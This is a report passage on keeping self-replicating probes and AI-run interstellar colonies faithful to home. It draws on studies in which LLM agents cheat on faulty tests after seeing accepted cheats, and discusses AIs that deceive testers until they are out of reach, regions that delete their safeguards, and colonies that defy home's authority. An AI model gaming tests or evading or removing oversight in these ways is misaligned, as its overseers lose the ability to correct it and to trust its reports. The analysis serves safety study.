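Agents also pick up behaviour from one another. Vaid (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that honest code could not pass. The instructions forbade tricks to get round the tests, but agents could report the fault. Most of the agents ran on one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with the same parameters and the same rule. Of the Luna agents working alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 4% among those who saw only honest work and 94% among those who saw a teammate's cheat labelled "accepted".

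Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was planted to cheat. In the first round after the planted agent cheated, 11% of agents cheated, and three rounds later 30% did. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Later correction only partly worked. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when a note was added that an audit had reversed the acceptance. After a warning from an honest agent, the cheating rate was 20% if nobody had yet accepted the cheat, but 82% if somebody had. That would be a serious weakness across 10 light-years, where a warning from home about a local practice can't arrive until at least 20 years after the practice began.

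Two of Vaid's results are more encouraging for the master design. First, replacing an agent removed most of the effect of seeing an accepted cheat. Agents who had seen one cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases, compared with 32% for agents who had not, but the figure fell to 39% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Menon and colleagues' agents, who inherited a full record of actions, often did worse, so the information a retiring instance passes to its successor may matter as much as how often the region replaces instances. Second, Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat, so susceptibility varies greatly between masters.

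Identical populations that develop separately can stay alike in some ways. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, ran a world of 50 agents ten times from the same starting point, for about 700 hours in total. Of 37 measures of the whole society, 32 stayed stable from run to run. Individual agents were easier to change. Giving one agent another's accumulated memories moved its behaviour about 60% of the way towards the donor's. Regions founded with the same population might therefore develop similar societies while their most experienced instances grew apart. Promoting one of those instances would carry its differences into the master.

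*Self-Emergence Agent Architecture* (2026) provides weaker evidence. Five identical agents settled into different lasting dispositions. One became impulsive within seven steps, and another changed twice before settling at step 508. But a feedback loop in the design reinforced whatever an agent already tended to do, so lasting differences were likely from the start.

These experiments show that identical parameters don't guarantee identical behaviour, and they identify some of the ways behaviour changes. They don't give a rate of divergence per century. Nearly all the agents ran for hours or days on fixed parameters, so the experiments measured changes in instances, which the master design discards. None followed a master through repeated revisions, where lasting divergence would build up.

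A test that finds no drift also gives only limited evidence that drift is rare. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs of Arike and colleagues' harder test. By a standard statistical rule, that result rules out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about one in 80. A region that completed 10,000 such runs a day could have up to about 125 failures daily without contradicting it. Showing that drift occurs in fewer than one run in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, and the region would have to repeat them after each revision of its master.

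## Building probes that cannot mutate or multiply without limit

A region can protect a stored master from errors by comparing several copies. But every new region starts with a probe, and the probe has to build the factory that builds the next probes. Errors can enter at each step, in the instructions or in the machinery, and selection will spread any error that makes a probe multiply faster. Most of the published ideas for preventing this come from the debate over why nobody has found an alien probe in the solar system.

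### The dispute between Sagan and Tipler

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilization with self-replicating probes would soon have one at every star. Since none has turned up here, he concluded that there are no other advanced civilizations in the galaxy. The astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleague William Newman answered in 1983 that a wise civilization would never build such probes, because a mutation might turn them against their makers or remove any limit on their reproduction, letting them convert all the matter in the galaxy into more probes.

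The engineer Ellery (2025), in *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System*, puts the feared outcome at about 10⁴⁷ probes after 150 generations, which would then start to eat one another. No real population could get that large, because even at one gram each, the probes would outweigh the galaxy many times over. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar flight, Sagan and Newman assumed a much higher rate of replication than Tipler did. But slow growth only postpones the problem. If one of Barlow's ten-million-tonne probes and its descendants doubled in number every 1,000 years, they would weigh as much as the Earth after about 49,000 years.

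A voluntary ban would be hard to keep. Forgan (2019), in *Predator-Prey Behaviour in Self-Replicating Interstellar Probes*, objects that civilizations are rarely united and that, once the technology is good enough, a very small group could launch the probes on its own. A civilization with a single copy authority could enforce a ban at home more easily, but it would have the same trouble as other civilizations in regions it hears from only once in decades.

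Tipler had already conceded the danger in his 1980 paper, but he argued that engineers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and could therefore build in restrictions so deep that any mutated probe would be stillborn. Building on this argument, Wiley (2011) suggested in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* that a simple checksum might be enough.

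### Checksums and encrypted instructions

A checksum is a short number calculated from a file. The designers calculate it once from the original instructions, and each new probe recalculates it from its own copy before building anything. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the checksum as an activation key. If the key is wrong, the machine stops construction, marks itself for disposal, or destroys itself.

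A checksum's protection depends on its length. A 32-bit checksum misses about one random change in 4.3 billion. Barlow estimates that exploring the galaxy would take about 1,000 generations and 4 × 10¹¹ replications, roughly one for each star. If every replication produced a faulty probe, a very pessimistic assumption, about 93 would pass a 32-bit check. With a 256-bit check, the chance that even one would pass is negligible.

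Wiley also compared the probes to living cells. A human body goes through about 10¹⁶ cell divisions in a lifetime, and many people never get cancer. He assumed 10¹¹ replications for the galaxy and concluded that the risk of a runaway probe should be about 100,000 times smaller than one person's risk of cancer, before counting the advantages of deliberate engineering. With Barlow's higher replication figure, it would be 25,000 times smaller. Cancer causes around 30% of deaths in developed countries, according to *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (Ellery, 2022), so with the factor of 25,000 the whole project would have about one chance in 80,000 of producing a runaway probe.

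The comparison shows that 4 × 10¹¹ is not an alarming number of copies, but that comparison is a poor way to estimate the risk. A human body cell can divide only about 50 times before its line stops, while Barlow's longest lines of probes run to 1,000 generations. Inherited faults would therefore have twenty times as many steps in which to build up. A runaway line of probes would also go on to the next star, whereas a tumour dies with the patient.

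A probe must also run the check correctly. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) discusses this problem for cellular automata, the grids of simple cells in which the mathematician John von Neumann first worked out how a machine could copy itself. If the whole grid is protected against errors, a machine that works inside it hasn't been shown to be reliable on its own. A robust replicator has to correct its own errors, and so would a probe at another star, because its surroundings would not correct them.

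*Universal Construction and Exact Self-Reproduction in Ternary McCulloch-Pitts Networks* (2026) describes a network of simplified neurons that copies itself even though its units sometimes misfire. Each unit reads several copies of every input and follows the majority. At one noise level, the chance of any failure during a complete self-copy of 1.66 million steps is at most about six in ten million. Over 1,000 generations, the chance is at most about one in 1,600. This kind of majority voting works only if each part's failure rate is below a certain threshold.

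Bostrom, citing the engineer Eric Drexler, mentions a stronger defence, in which the makers encrypt a replicator's control system so that almost any random change would destroy the replicator. A probe could store its instructions in scrambled form and unscramble them in blocks as it works. With a suitable cipher, a single flipped bit turns a whole block into gibberish. Small errors then produce broken probes rather than slightly different ones, so natural selection has no working variants to favour. Freitas and Merkle, quoting Eliezer Yudkowsky, add that engineered machines already tend to fail when altered because they contain precise patterns that break easily, whereas organisms evolved through small changes and so tend to survive them.

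An encrypted probe has to keep decrypting its own instructions, so a version with unencrypted instructions would multiply slightly faster. Random error could hardly produce that version, since it would have to decrypt the entire file and replace the part that reads it. But a capable AI on board could do both, because the probe must carry the key to work.

### When the tools wear out but the files are perfect

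Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, described a failure that no checksum can detect. He took the idea from ribosomes, the parts of a cell that make proteins. Ribosomes are partly made of protein, so they make parts of new ribosomes. If they are too inaccurate, each generation is worse than the last until protein production collapses, which biologists call an *error catastrophe*. Above a critical accuracy, which living cells normally maintain, the error rate settles at a stable level.

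A probe's factory also makes the tools that will make the next factory. Cutting, welding and weighing are never perfectly accurate, so the offspring's tools could be slightly worse than the parent's even if every bit of the software is intact. Kowald's model gives the condition of a probe after n generations as

S(n) = qⁿ

where q is the share of its function that each generation keeps. He set q at 0.95, a loss of 5% per generation, and assumed that a probe can no longer reproduce once its condition falls to 10%. Worn probes also build more slowly:

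T(n) = 425 / (S(n) − 0.1) years

The number 425 makes the first generation take 500 years. With stars 5 light-years apart, the formulas give these figures:

| Generation | Distance from home (light-years) | Condition | Years to build the next probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 95% | 500 |
| 10 | 50 | 60% | 850 |
| 20 | 100 | 36% | 1,600 |
| 30 | 150 | 21% | 3,700 |
| 40 | 200 | 13% | 15,000 |
| 44 | 220 | 10.5% | 91,000 |

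The 45th generation falls just below 10%, so the expansion never gets past 225 light-years. At one hundredth of the speed of light, the probes cover the first 100 light-years in 29,000 years and the next 100 in another 114,000 years.

The result is very sensitive to the 5% loss, which Kowald chose for illustration. A calculation made for this report shows that at a loss of 1% the probes would last 229 generations, and at 0.23% they would last the 1,000 generations that Barlow needs. The model also assumes that each generation inherits all the wear of the previous ones. Ellery's 2025 paper proposes two remedies, error-correcting codes and precise measurement and calibration. Error-correcting codes would not help here, since Kowald's probes fail even when their files are perfect. Calibration does address the problem. The wavelength of light from a given atom is the same at every star, so a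 factory that checks its tools against it can avoid passing on its parent's errors.

Calibration wouldn't have to be very good. Suppose each generation adds a new loss of 5% but removes half of the loss it inherited, measured on a logarithmic scale so that losses add up. The probes' condition would then settle at about 90%. Even if calibration removed only 3% of the inherited loss, their condition would settle at about 18%, and they would keep reproducing slowly forever.

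Kowald accepts that a stable probe is possible but argues that nobody would want to build one. High accuracy requires more checks and more equipment, which makes replication slower. He estimates that even beings who had abolished ageing would live only about 1,000 years on average before disease or an accident killed them, and he takes a few thousand years as the upper limit on lifespan for any species. Reaching stars 200 light-years away would take 40,000 years, and distant systems matter less because they pose less of a military threat and add fewer discoveries. He concludes that rational designers would choose a fast probe that eventually fails.

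Kowald's numbers can be used to compare his probe with a more careful one that takes twice as long to build its offspring, 1,000 years instead of 500, but never deteriorates. The careful probe would reach 100 light-years after 30,000 years, almost as soon as Kowald's. It would reach 200 light-years after 60,000 years, when Kowald's would still need another 83,000 years to get there. The faster design is better only for builders who don't care what happens after about 30,000 years.

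An AI civilization that can restore its members from a master copy has no natural lifespan to set such a limit. Kowald's second reason, that resources are scarce and everyone would rather finish a project sooner, could still apply. But a civilization that wants to control copying has a further reason to devote resources to accuracy, because the computers that run the checks wear out too.

Worn machinery could also pass on its flaws. Freitas and Merkle relayed a warning from C. Phoenix that a flawed robot arm might build arms with the same flaw, even with the blueprint unchanged. Yudkowsky compared this to prions, misfolded proteins that spread their shape without any change in DNA. If such a flaw happened to speed up building, selection could favour it, and the checks on the files would not detect it. Inspecting finished parts against outside standards would catch most such flaws.

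### Limits on numbers

Perfectly copied probes can still become too numerous. Barlow suggested software limits on how many probes a factory may build and on how many generations may follow. In a simple generation counter, each probe carries a number, gives its offspring a number one lower, and builds nothing if its own number is zero.

Body cells have a similar counter. The ends of their chromosomes carry protective caps called telomeres, which shorten each time the cell divides. When they become too short, the cell stops dividing. Ellery's 2022 paper studied this mechanism as a model for machines and found that counters are vulnerable to uncontrolled copying, as in cancer. Germ cells make an enzyme, telomerase, that rebuilds the caps, and 85 to 90% of human tumours switch it back on. Most other tumours lengthen their caps by copying them from one chromosome to another.

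A counter set high enough for probes to cross the galaxy would also put no useful limit on their numbers. Crossing the galaxy in the way Barlow describes would take about 1,000 generations, but if every factory built ten full probes, the twelfth generation alone would outnumber the galaxy's stars.

A low counter that a regional authority could renew would work better. If the counter allowed five generations and each flight covered 100 light-years, a faulty line in which every factory built ten probes would end after about 111,000 probes, all within 500 light-years. A colony that wanted a renewal would wait at most 1,000 years for an answer from the authority that set the counter, about as long as Barlow's colonies need to build a factory. A cell can escape its limit on division because it carries the gene for telomerase. A probe could carry only the public key that verifies a renewal, while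 the private key that signs one stays with the regional authority. Tampering could then remove the limit only by disabling the check itself.

Barlow also proposed that most probes be unable to reproduce. After the first million or so systems, explorers would know roughly what to expect, so each branching colony could send out about ten full probes, analogous to a master, and many reduced ones, analogous to its instances. The reduced probes would carry the survey robots but not the assembler that makes factory parts. They would explore, report back and eventually run out of fuel, and a full probe would follow only if they found something interesting. Barlow estimates that this would cut the number of full replications by a factor of about 1,000, to roughly 4 × 10⁸.

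Other restrictions suit lunar machines better than interstellar probes. In *To evolve or not to evolve* (2019), Ellery and Eiben planned replicating machines for a lunar base. They would withhold certain metals that the machines can't obtain locally, fix the settings of their neural networks so that they can't learn, and prevent them from transmitting to one another. Ellery later noted that a kill switch based on a central supply can't work for an interstellar probe, which leaves error correction as the main safeguard. Banning transmissions would keep infected updates from spreading between colonies, but it would also prevent Barlow's colonies from passing on an order to stop.

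### Probes that feed on probes

A rule of one factory per star would limit numbers more directly than any counter, but a newly arrived probe would have to recognise the machines already there as its own kind. If it failed to, it might use them as raw material.

In 2005 Christopher Chyba and Kevin Hand suggested that mutant probes that preyed on other probes would keep the number of probes down. Taking apart another probe probably requires less energy than mining and refining ore, so such a mutant might prosper. Wiley answered that these predators would struggle to catch their prey, because the original probes spread outwards at full speed, a chase between stars is hardly possible, and the predators also have to stop and reproduce.

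Forgan tested the idea with the Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists use to model predators and prey such as foxes and rabbits. He simulated 500 stars, each with its own predator and prey probes, and let both kinds travel between neighbouring stars. Both populations rose and fell, often settling towards a balance, but the original probes usually survived in large numbers. When few probes travelled, the balance took up to 400 million years to form.

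Chen, Ni and Ong (2022), in *Lotka-Volterra Models for Extraterrestrial Self-Replicating Probes*, pointed out that foxes starve without rabbits, but a mutant probe could still mine asteroids. With x original probes and y predators, their equations are

dx/dt = αx − βxy − Bx

dy/dt = δxy − γy + Ay + Bx

The originals multiply at rate α and decline through predation (βxy) and mutation (Bx). The predators increase when they eat originals (δxy), when they consume ordinary raw material (Ay) and when originals mutate into predators (Bx), and they die at rate γ. Forgan's model lacked the Ay term.

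The paper's main example uses α = 1, β = 0.5, γ = 0.2, A = 0.95 and B = 0.01. The originals can increase only while there are fewer than (α − B)/β predators, which is about two in the model's arbitrary units. But the predators grow at a rate of at least A − γ = 0.75 even without eating any probes. They soon pass that level and stay above it, so the originals die out and the predators replace them. The result is the same when B is zero, so a single mutation is enough.

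The model does not include distance, and the original probes in it never defend themselves. Wiley's point about the chase therefore still matters, and probes at the frontier would probably outlast those behind them. But within a settled region, one recognition fault could be enough to cause the replacement of every probe that home had approved.

Chen and colleagues advise designers against using a kill code that shuts down any probe that has mutated too far to count as kin. Such a code ties feeding to recognition, and a mutation that damaged both might create predators that eat only the original probes. These predators can't grow without prey, so the two populations would rise and fall together or settle into a balance. The total would stop growing exponentially, which they count as a failure because they take fast growth to be the purpose of the probes.

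A civilization that wants to control copying should reverse the paper's advice. The paper favors the outcome in which mutants replace the originals and spread without limit, and warns against the one in which the originals survive. In one of its examples, where predators eat only originals and break down easily, the populations balance at about 47,600 originals for every two predators.

Recognition could also fail without any mutation. If a colony accepts as kin only probes whose version is on its list, it could mistake a newer probe for a foreign machine after a long break in communication. Checking the probe's chain of certificates back to home's key would avoid this, because the colony wouldn't need to know the version in advance. A rule against dismantling any working machine, whoever made it, would be even safer because it doesn't depend on recognition.

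### Changes that pass every check

All these safeguards compare a probe with an approved design, so they don't prevent changes to the design itself. For example, the region at the flaring star will want the probes it launches to other flaring stars to have the same tripled memory as its master. If the region is allowed to approve its own designs, it calculates a new checksum and encrypts the new instructions, and the safeguards then reject any probe built to the old design. If only home is allowed to approve designs, the region must either wait for permission or launch probes it knows are likely to fail.

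A region could remove the safeguards. Its factory might accept only signed designs, but the region has the ore, robots and knowledge to build a second factory that accepts any design. Deleting a generation counter is a small edit for an AI that understands the program. The farthest colonies would then descend from the regions that had deleted their counters, just as they would from colonies that stopped asking home.

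Barlow thought it might be wise to limit the probes' intelligence. They would need great skill in narrow tasks, such as identifying the minerals in an asteroid, but not a human level of initiative. A limited probe would be less able to redesign itself, but also less able to cope with unforeseen conditions at its target star. The limit wouldn't suit an AI civilization that wants to live in new regions as well as explore them, because it would have to send its most capable minds there.

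Wiley instead wanted a probe at least as intelligent as a human, which would recognise a dangerously abnormal offspring. He argued that a problem should not be held against self-replicating probes if nobody can imagine it arising among brilliant and wise humans exploring the galaxy. By this test, runaway mutation is not a good objection, because such explorers would notice that something had gone wrong with their children. But deliberate change remains a concern, since brilliant and wise people might well decide, a thousand years into their journey, that their instructions no longer made sense.

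## Goals and rules fixed before departure

A region that can redesign its probes can also remove all their safeguards, so home ultimately depends on the region's goals. One plan therefore gives up unity of command and unity of state, and instead sets the same goals and the same rules for settling disputes for every expedition before departure. The expeditions then follow them without further contact. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Forethought argues that this could work at any distance, even between galaxies.

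### Five steps to unity without contact

The argument concerns what advanced AI would make feasible, given enough effort. Forethought doesn't predict that anyone will make the effort. Its passage on space is short and relies on the rest of the work. Set out in full, the reasoning runs as follows:

1. Home can specify a goal in enough detail to guide decisions that nobody foresaw.
2. Home can build AIs that sincerely pursue that goal.
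3. Error correction keeps the specification identical in every expedition.
4. Each expedition goes on pursuing the goal correctly as it learns and as its surroundings change.
5. If two expeditions meet after developing different methods, they settle the differences by a procedure that home fixed before departure and that error correction has preserved as exactly as the goal.

No step needs a message from home. If all five hold, a colony a million light-years away is as faithful as one next door.

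A written goal rarely covers cases that its writers never imagined, so Forethought proposes storing the goal as a mind that can be consulted. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they never saw. But an emulation of a founder, or an AI that had spent years discussing borderline cases with the founders, could consider the details of a new case and judge it.

Building AIs that sincerely hold the goal is the hardest step at present. Forethought accepts that nobody has solved this problem, but thinks a dominant civilization would face an easier version. Human-level AI would be enough, and a civilization that could forbid rival systems could run very slow and expensive checks.

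Those checks could miss an AI that behaves well in every test and badly only in situations that testers can't fake, such as a very long series of events. This matters especially for expeditions, because a thousand years of consistent experience at another star would take a lot of resources to simulate at home. An AI that meant to wait until it was out of reach would therefore know when it was. Forethought suggests supervising AIs closely in such situations and reading their internal computations. Somebody has to do both on the spot, so the supervisors must travel with the expedition and stay faithful too.

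Forethought relies on institutions to keep AIs pursuing the goal correctly, which is harder than storing it accurately. These institutions would reset AIs often, retest them as they learn, and let copies that have learned less veto proposals from copies that have learned more.

These methods might make failure rare, but an expanding civilization faces the risk again with every new colony. A calculation made for this report assumes that each generation of colonies has one chance in 1,000 of losing the goal and that no colony ever regains it. After the 1,000 generations that Barlow expects a crossing of the galaxy to take, only about 37% of the frontier would still hold the goal. With one chance in 100,000, about 99% would, but even 1% of the galaxy's stars is billions of systems.

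Colonies that had lost the goal might keep spreading, because each needs only some reason of its own to found the next, as Olson noted.

### Staying close, or taking the original along

Forethought also describes a modest version, in which a civilization that goes to space only to outlive the Earth could stop at a few neighbouring solar systems, a few light-years apart. At that range a central interpreter can still answer questions, and the civilization can devote a great deal of resources to getting a single interpretation right.

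A ruling is useful even where the goal doesn't settle a question, because it gives everyone the same answer and so prevents conflict over different readings of the goal. But a central interpreter is a single point of failure. Forethought would reduce that risk by having several interpreters, who resolve their disagreements before anyone acts on a ruling.

Such a civilization could still include all of Barlow's Level 1 colonies, of which there may be as many as 100.

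Regions farther away would have to rely on a stored copy of the interpreter, which gives the answer home would have given on the day the expedition left. If home has since changed its position for good reasons, the copy's answers won't reflect those reasons. Home can transmit newer copies, but these are also out of date when they arrive.

Home can also keep a copy of the master that left with the expedition and ask it how the region would respond to a flare, a fuel shortage or the discovery of life. Home then knows the region's policy, but not which of these events has happened. The copy's answers become less reliable each time the region revises its master.

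Predictions of this kind stay accurate forever only if both sides stop changing in the respects that matter. A civilization that wants to spread without limit therefore has to freeze the values its regions use to predict one another, while one that wants to go on rethinking its values has to keep its regions close enough to exchange new copies. If only the leaders' values were frozen, everyone else's beliefs would drift further and further from the laws they live under. A compromise is to freeze a short constitution and let regions differ on everything it doesn't cover.

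Regions could think freely and still end up agreeing if careful reflection leads minds with different starting points to the same conclusions. Forethought considers such convergence possible. If it occurs, a civilization could lock in arbitrary values only by forbidding some kinds of inquiry.

### Choosing alike without a signal

Identical programs given identical inputs produce the same output, so regions could also coordinate without any messages. Decision theorists study this idea through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. In *Can you control the past* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers a version played by two perfect copies of one AI.

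His payoffs also apply to two regions, A and B, that lie 10 light-years apart. Each is run by an exact copy of the same AI, and each copy wants energy only for its own region. On the same day, each copy must use its transmitter either to send the other region a design that will save that region 1,000 units of energy or to do a local job that will save its own region 1 unit.

| | B sends | B stays on the home job |
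|---|---|---|
| A sends | A gets 1,000, B gets 1,000 | A gets 0, B gets 1,001 |
| A stays on the home job | A gets 1,001, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Under *causal decision theory*, an agent picks the action with the best effects. A's choice can't affect B's, because news of it takes ten years to arrive. Whatever B does, A gets 1 more unit by staying on the home job. The same is true of B, so both stay and get 1 unit each.

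Carlsmith thinks withholding the design is plainly a mistake. The copies can't choose differently, so either both get 1,000 or both get 1. *Evidential decision theory* tells an agent to pick the action it would be happiest to learn it had taken, which here is sending the design.

Philosophers disagree about which decision theory is right. Newcomb's problem is a related puzzle in which a reliable predictor has already decided whether to put a million dollars in a box. Carlsmith cites a 2009 survey in which 31% of philosophers gave the causal answer to the puzzle, 21% gave the evidential answer and 47% gave another response.

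A civilization that designs its own AIs can largely avoid the dispute, because it can decide which theory they follow. It can also remove the dilemma by giving both copies a goal that doesn't refer to either copy. If A cares equally about energy saved at either star, sending the design is worth 1,000 and the home job is worth 1, whatever B does. Both theories then lead to the same choice. Cooperation therefore depends mainly on shared goals, and identical reasoning is a fallback for copies whose goals are partly selfish.

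The copies don't have to be perfect for the fallback to work. Suppose that the other region makes the same choice with probability q, that the design is worth b to the region receiving it, and that sending it means giving up c. For an agent that reasons in the evidential way, sending is better if

q > 1/2 + c/(2b)

With the payoffs in the table, q only needs to be slightly above 50%. If the design is worth only twice what the sender gives up, q must exceed 75%. Two regions that agree on 98% of such choices, about as often as the two fresh instances of one master in the earlier example, should help each other whenever helping costs less than 96% of the benefit.

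Timing is a bigger obstacle. Carlsmith points out that a copy who knows the other has already chosen has received a different input, and so may reason differently. This will happen often between stars, where a region usually learns what its neighbour did ten years ago and then decides how to respond. It might conclude that the neighbour's choice is settled, so it may as well keep its own unit. A neighbour with the same mind could foresee this and send nothing.

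Carlsmith suspects that under a good theory, agents would follow the policy they would have wanted to commit to before learning what they now know, though he finds it very unclear which policy that is. Regions could settle which policy to follow by writing it down before they part, for example "return any help you receive, even if the helper can no longer withdraw it".

Being identical is a drawback when copies need to do different things. *Identifiability Problem for Superrational Decision Theories* describes two games in which each player picks heads or tails. Exact copies always win if the goal is to match, because any rule they share leads them to the same side. For the same reason, they always lose if the goal is to pick different sides.

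Regions would face the second kind of game whenever only one of them should act. Suppose an empty star lies halfway between A and B, and one colony there is useful but two would be wasteful. Copies with the same information would both launch or both hold back. If each tossed its own coin to decide, exactly one would launch half the time, which is the best that copies following the same rule can do without messages. If they could wait ten years, each could broadcast a random 20-digit binary number, and the copy with the lower number would take the star. They would tie about once in a million draws. More simply, home could number the expeditions before they leave and give the star to the expedition with the lower number.

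### Same rules, different readings

Numbering works for an empty star because neither region's copies mind losing it. Copies that each wanted the star's energy for themselves would be rivals. Identical reasoning can help such copies trade, as in the game above, but they can't both use the same fuel.

Goals are hard to write without the words "my" or "our". For example, home would want every region to protect its own master version from damage, and an AI that follows this instruction will put its own region first in an emergency.

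Other difficulties arise when old wording has to cover new circumstances. Forethought lists a requirement to make future decisions democratically among the goals that a civilization might preserve. Suppose the founders wrote this as one vote per person, at a time when nobody could copy a person. Centuries later, two regions follow the text in different ways. One gives a vote to each of 10,000 instances of one master, so whoever controls copying controls the elections. The other gives one vote to each master version, so 10,000 working minds share a single vote.

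A stored founder could rule on the question, but would first have to learn a great deal about instances and masters, and those lessons might change the founder's idea of democracy. Forethought proposes checking for this by giving a fair summary of the better-informed copy's conclusion to a copy that hasn't had the lessons. If the second copy is confident that the conclusion breaks a rule it never wanted broken, the better-informed copy has probably drifted.

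Regions can also agree on what a rule means but disagree about whether it applies yet. Suppose a rule requires the nearest region to take over issuing new master versions if home falls silent for 50 years. Region A is 4 light-years from home, and region C is 10 light-years away in the opposite direction. Home's transmitter fails in year 0 and works again from year 52.

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
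| 4 | A receives home's last signal |
| 54 | After 50 years of silence, A takes over and announces it |
| 56 | A hears home again and hands the power back |
| 62 | C hears home again |
| 68 | C receives A's announcement from year 54 |
| 70 | C receives A's withdrawal from year 56 |

Home was already transmitting again when A took over, but A could not know that. From year 68 to year 70, C had validly signed orders from two authorities, although nobody had broken a rule. Home could add a rule that its own orders take precedence whenever a region can receive them. But it would have to anticipate every such case before departure, and A may have issued a new version during the two years when it was legitimately in charge.

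### Two heirs meet

In the earlier example, the region at the flaring star broke with home in year 3,400. It counted the self-copying films under the ice of a moon as alive, and home did not. Suppose that representatives of both meet 10,000 years later at a third star, and each side claims to be the faithful one. Home has an unbroken chain of certificates back to the founding key, and a founding rule that regions must accept its rulings. The region appeals to the founding purpose of cataloguing living things and harming none. Both still have a reunion procedure from before the first departure. The details below are invented, but the procedure uses methods that Forethought suggests for interpreting goals.

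The two sides begin by comparing digital fingerprints of the stored original. The fingerprints match, so they will be using the same standard. The match is no evidence that either side has obeyed the original, since a region can preserve a document perfectly and ignore it.

Next, they need an agreed history. Each side wrote its own records and could have altered them, but other regions received both sides' broadcasts at the time and may have kept them. A forger's history would have to match archives at many other stars.

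They then start 1,000 fresh copies of the original and give every copy both sides' arguments. The region gets 170 votes from the 500 copies that read home's case first and 350 from the 500 that read the region's case first, so it wins by 520 votes to 480. But the order of reading made a difference of 180 votes, far more than the 40-vote margin, which is a sign that the original has no settled view on whether the films are alive.

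A well-written procedure would say what to do in that case. Forethought suggests that when an institution can't resolve a dilemma safely, it should pick an option that may be second-best but is certainly not catastrophic. Here that means leaving the films alone, because mining would destroy them permanently and can be started later. The region gets what it wanted for the moon without being recognized as the faithful heir.

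The founders' instructions to serve their purpose and to obey home now conflict, so it is unclear whether the region or home is being faithful to them. The region has the better claim if faithfulness means serving the purpose, but home does if it means following the line of authority. The founders could have ranked the two instructions before departure. However, putting authority first would have bound every region to home's mistakes, and putting purpose first would have let any region that felt sure of its own interpretation leave in good conscience.

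Both sides must also accept the result. The region has already rejected two rulings that went against it. Forethought claims only that a procedure could settle disagreements about method between branches that still share a goal. Those branches have good reason to follow it, but a branch that has abandoned the goal does not, and it may also have rewritten the procedure.

### A guard on every probe

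A less ambitious plan is to fix a few prohibitions and leave goals open. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes requiring every probe leaving the solar system to carry a superintelligent AI that stays more powerful than anyone else in the new colony. The title refers to the philosopher Robert Nozick's "nightwatchman state", a government that only protects people from violence and theft and enforces contracts. The AI would enforce a short code that protects property rights and forbids creating suffering on an astronomical scale or doing anything that might destroy the universe. Colonists would otherwise govern themselves.

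Forethought argues that if one galaxy attacks another, its neighbours may not find out for millions of years, so punishment afterwards is no use and a nightwatchman on the spot has to prevent the attack. The nightwatchman would also stop any probe from leaving unless it carried a copy of the nightwatchman. It would therefore hold one part of copy authority at every star. Identical nightwatchmen would refuse the same probes everywhere without exchanging messages.

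Reliability is the weak point, since a fault shared by all the nightwatchmen would affect every colony at once. Giving colonies different designs would avoid this, but Forethought notes that more designs mean a greater chance that one of them is flawed. This report's own illustrative calculation assumes that any design has a 1% chance of a serious flaw. With one design, there is a 1% chance that every colony has a flawed nightwatchman. With ten independent designs, the chance that at least one is flawed rises to 9.6%, but each flaw affects only a tenth of the colonies. The expected share of colonies with a flawed nightwatchman is 1% either way. Ten designs are better if the worst result of a flaw is bad government in the affected colonies. If a single colony could destroy everybody else, one design is nearly ten times safer.

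The guard would have to watch every large industrial site and every powerful new AI, which many people would find intolerable surveillance. Forethought would probably oppose its own proposal without strong guarantees that the nightwatchmen would enforce only the narrow code. Forethought also suggests that the nightwatchmen might switch themselves off once the galaxies have drifted too far apart to affect one another, but then nobody would be left to prevent extreme suffering inside a galaxy.

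### Mistakes that nobody can recall

The moral objection to all these plans is that, if they work, they will preserve the moral mistakes of the people who set the goals. *For A Deep Reflection* points out that people who had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and those who left sixty years ago might have taken segregation. It suggests that settlers today might export factory farming. *The most important thing we'll ever do* argues that whoever reaches space first will probably make very serious moral mistakes, and that building an excellent world requires getting almost every important moral question right.

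Leaving values open is no safeguard, though, because later generations could come to value something terrible and fix that in place instead. It may also be too late to coordinate once independent groups have set off in different directions, which Forethought counts as a form of lock-in itself. The practical question is how to keep the chance to correct a mistake.

**Goals that defer to later orders.** Home could instruct a probe to settle, do nothing irreversible and wait for orders signed with home's key. This instruction would take up a negligible part of the probe's memory. Home could then launch the probe before choosing its final goals. If home deliberated for 1,000 years after launch, a probe that settled 100 light-years away in year 200 would receive its final goals in year 1,100, 900 years after arriving. Olson's limit on replies from distant galaxies would not prevent this, because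 the orders only have to travel one way.

Whoever steals the key or takes over home commands every waiting colony. Home may also become worse over 1,000 years. Forethought's nightwatchmen have the same problem, because they would accept changes to the code from legitimate authorities. A code that is easy to change allows moral progress that a rigid one may prevent, but it also invites somebody to rewrite it.

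Several philosophers have suggested that humanity should work out what is valuable before it does anything irreversible in space. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, the economist Robin Hanson quotes proposals for this reflection to last from centuries (Toby Ord) to perhaps a million years (William MacAskill), and calls the idea spectacularly bad. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that with AI doing much of the thinking, a few years might achieve more than humans could in 1,000.

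Delaying departure shrinks the reachable volume only slightly. Each year of waiting shortens the reach of light, which Olson puts at 16.6 billion light-years, by about one light-year. A calculation made for this report found that waiting 1,000 years loses about one part in 5.5 million of the reachable volume, and waiting a million years loses about 0.02%. The estimate leaves out the starlight wasted in the meantime and any volume lost to another civilization that expands first.

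The greater difficulty is enforcing the reflection. A group that launches during it takes the nearest stars and spreads its own values, so every other group has a reason to launch first. Reflection before launch therefore needs an authority that can keep every group at home, something close to Bostrom's singleton.

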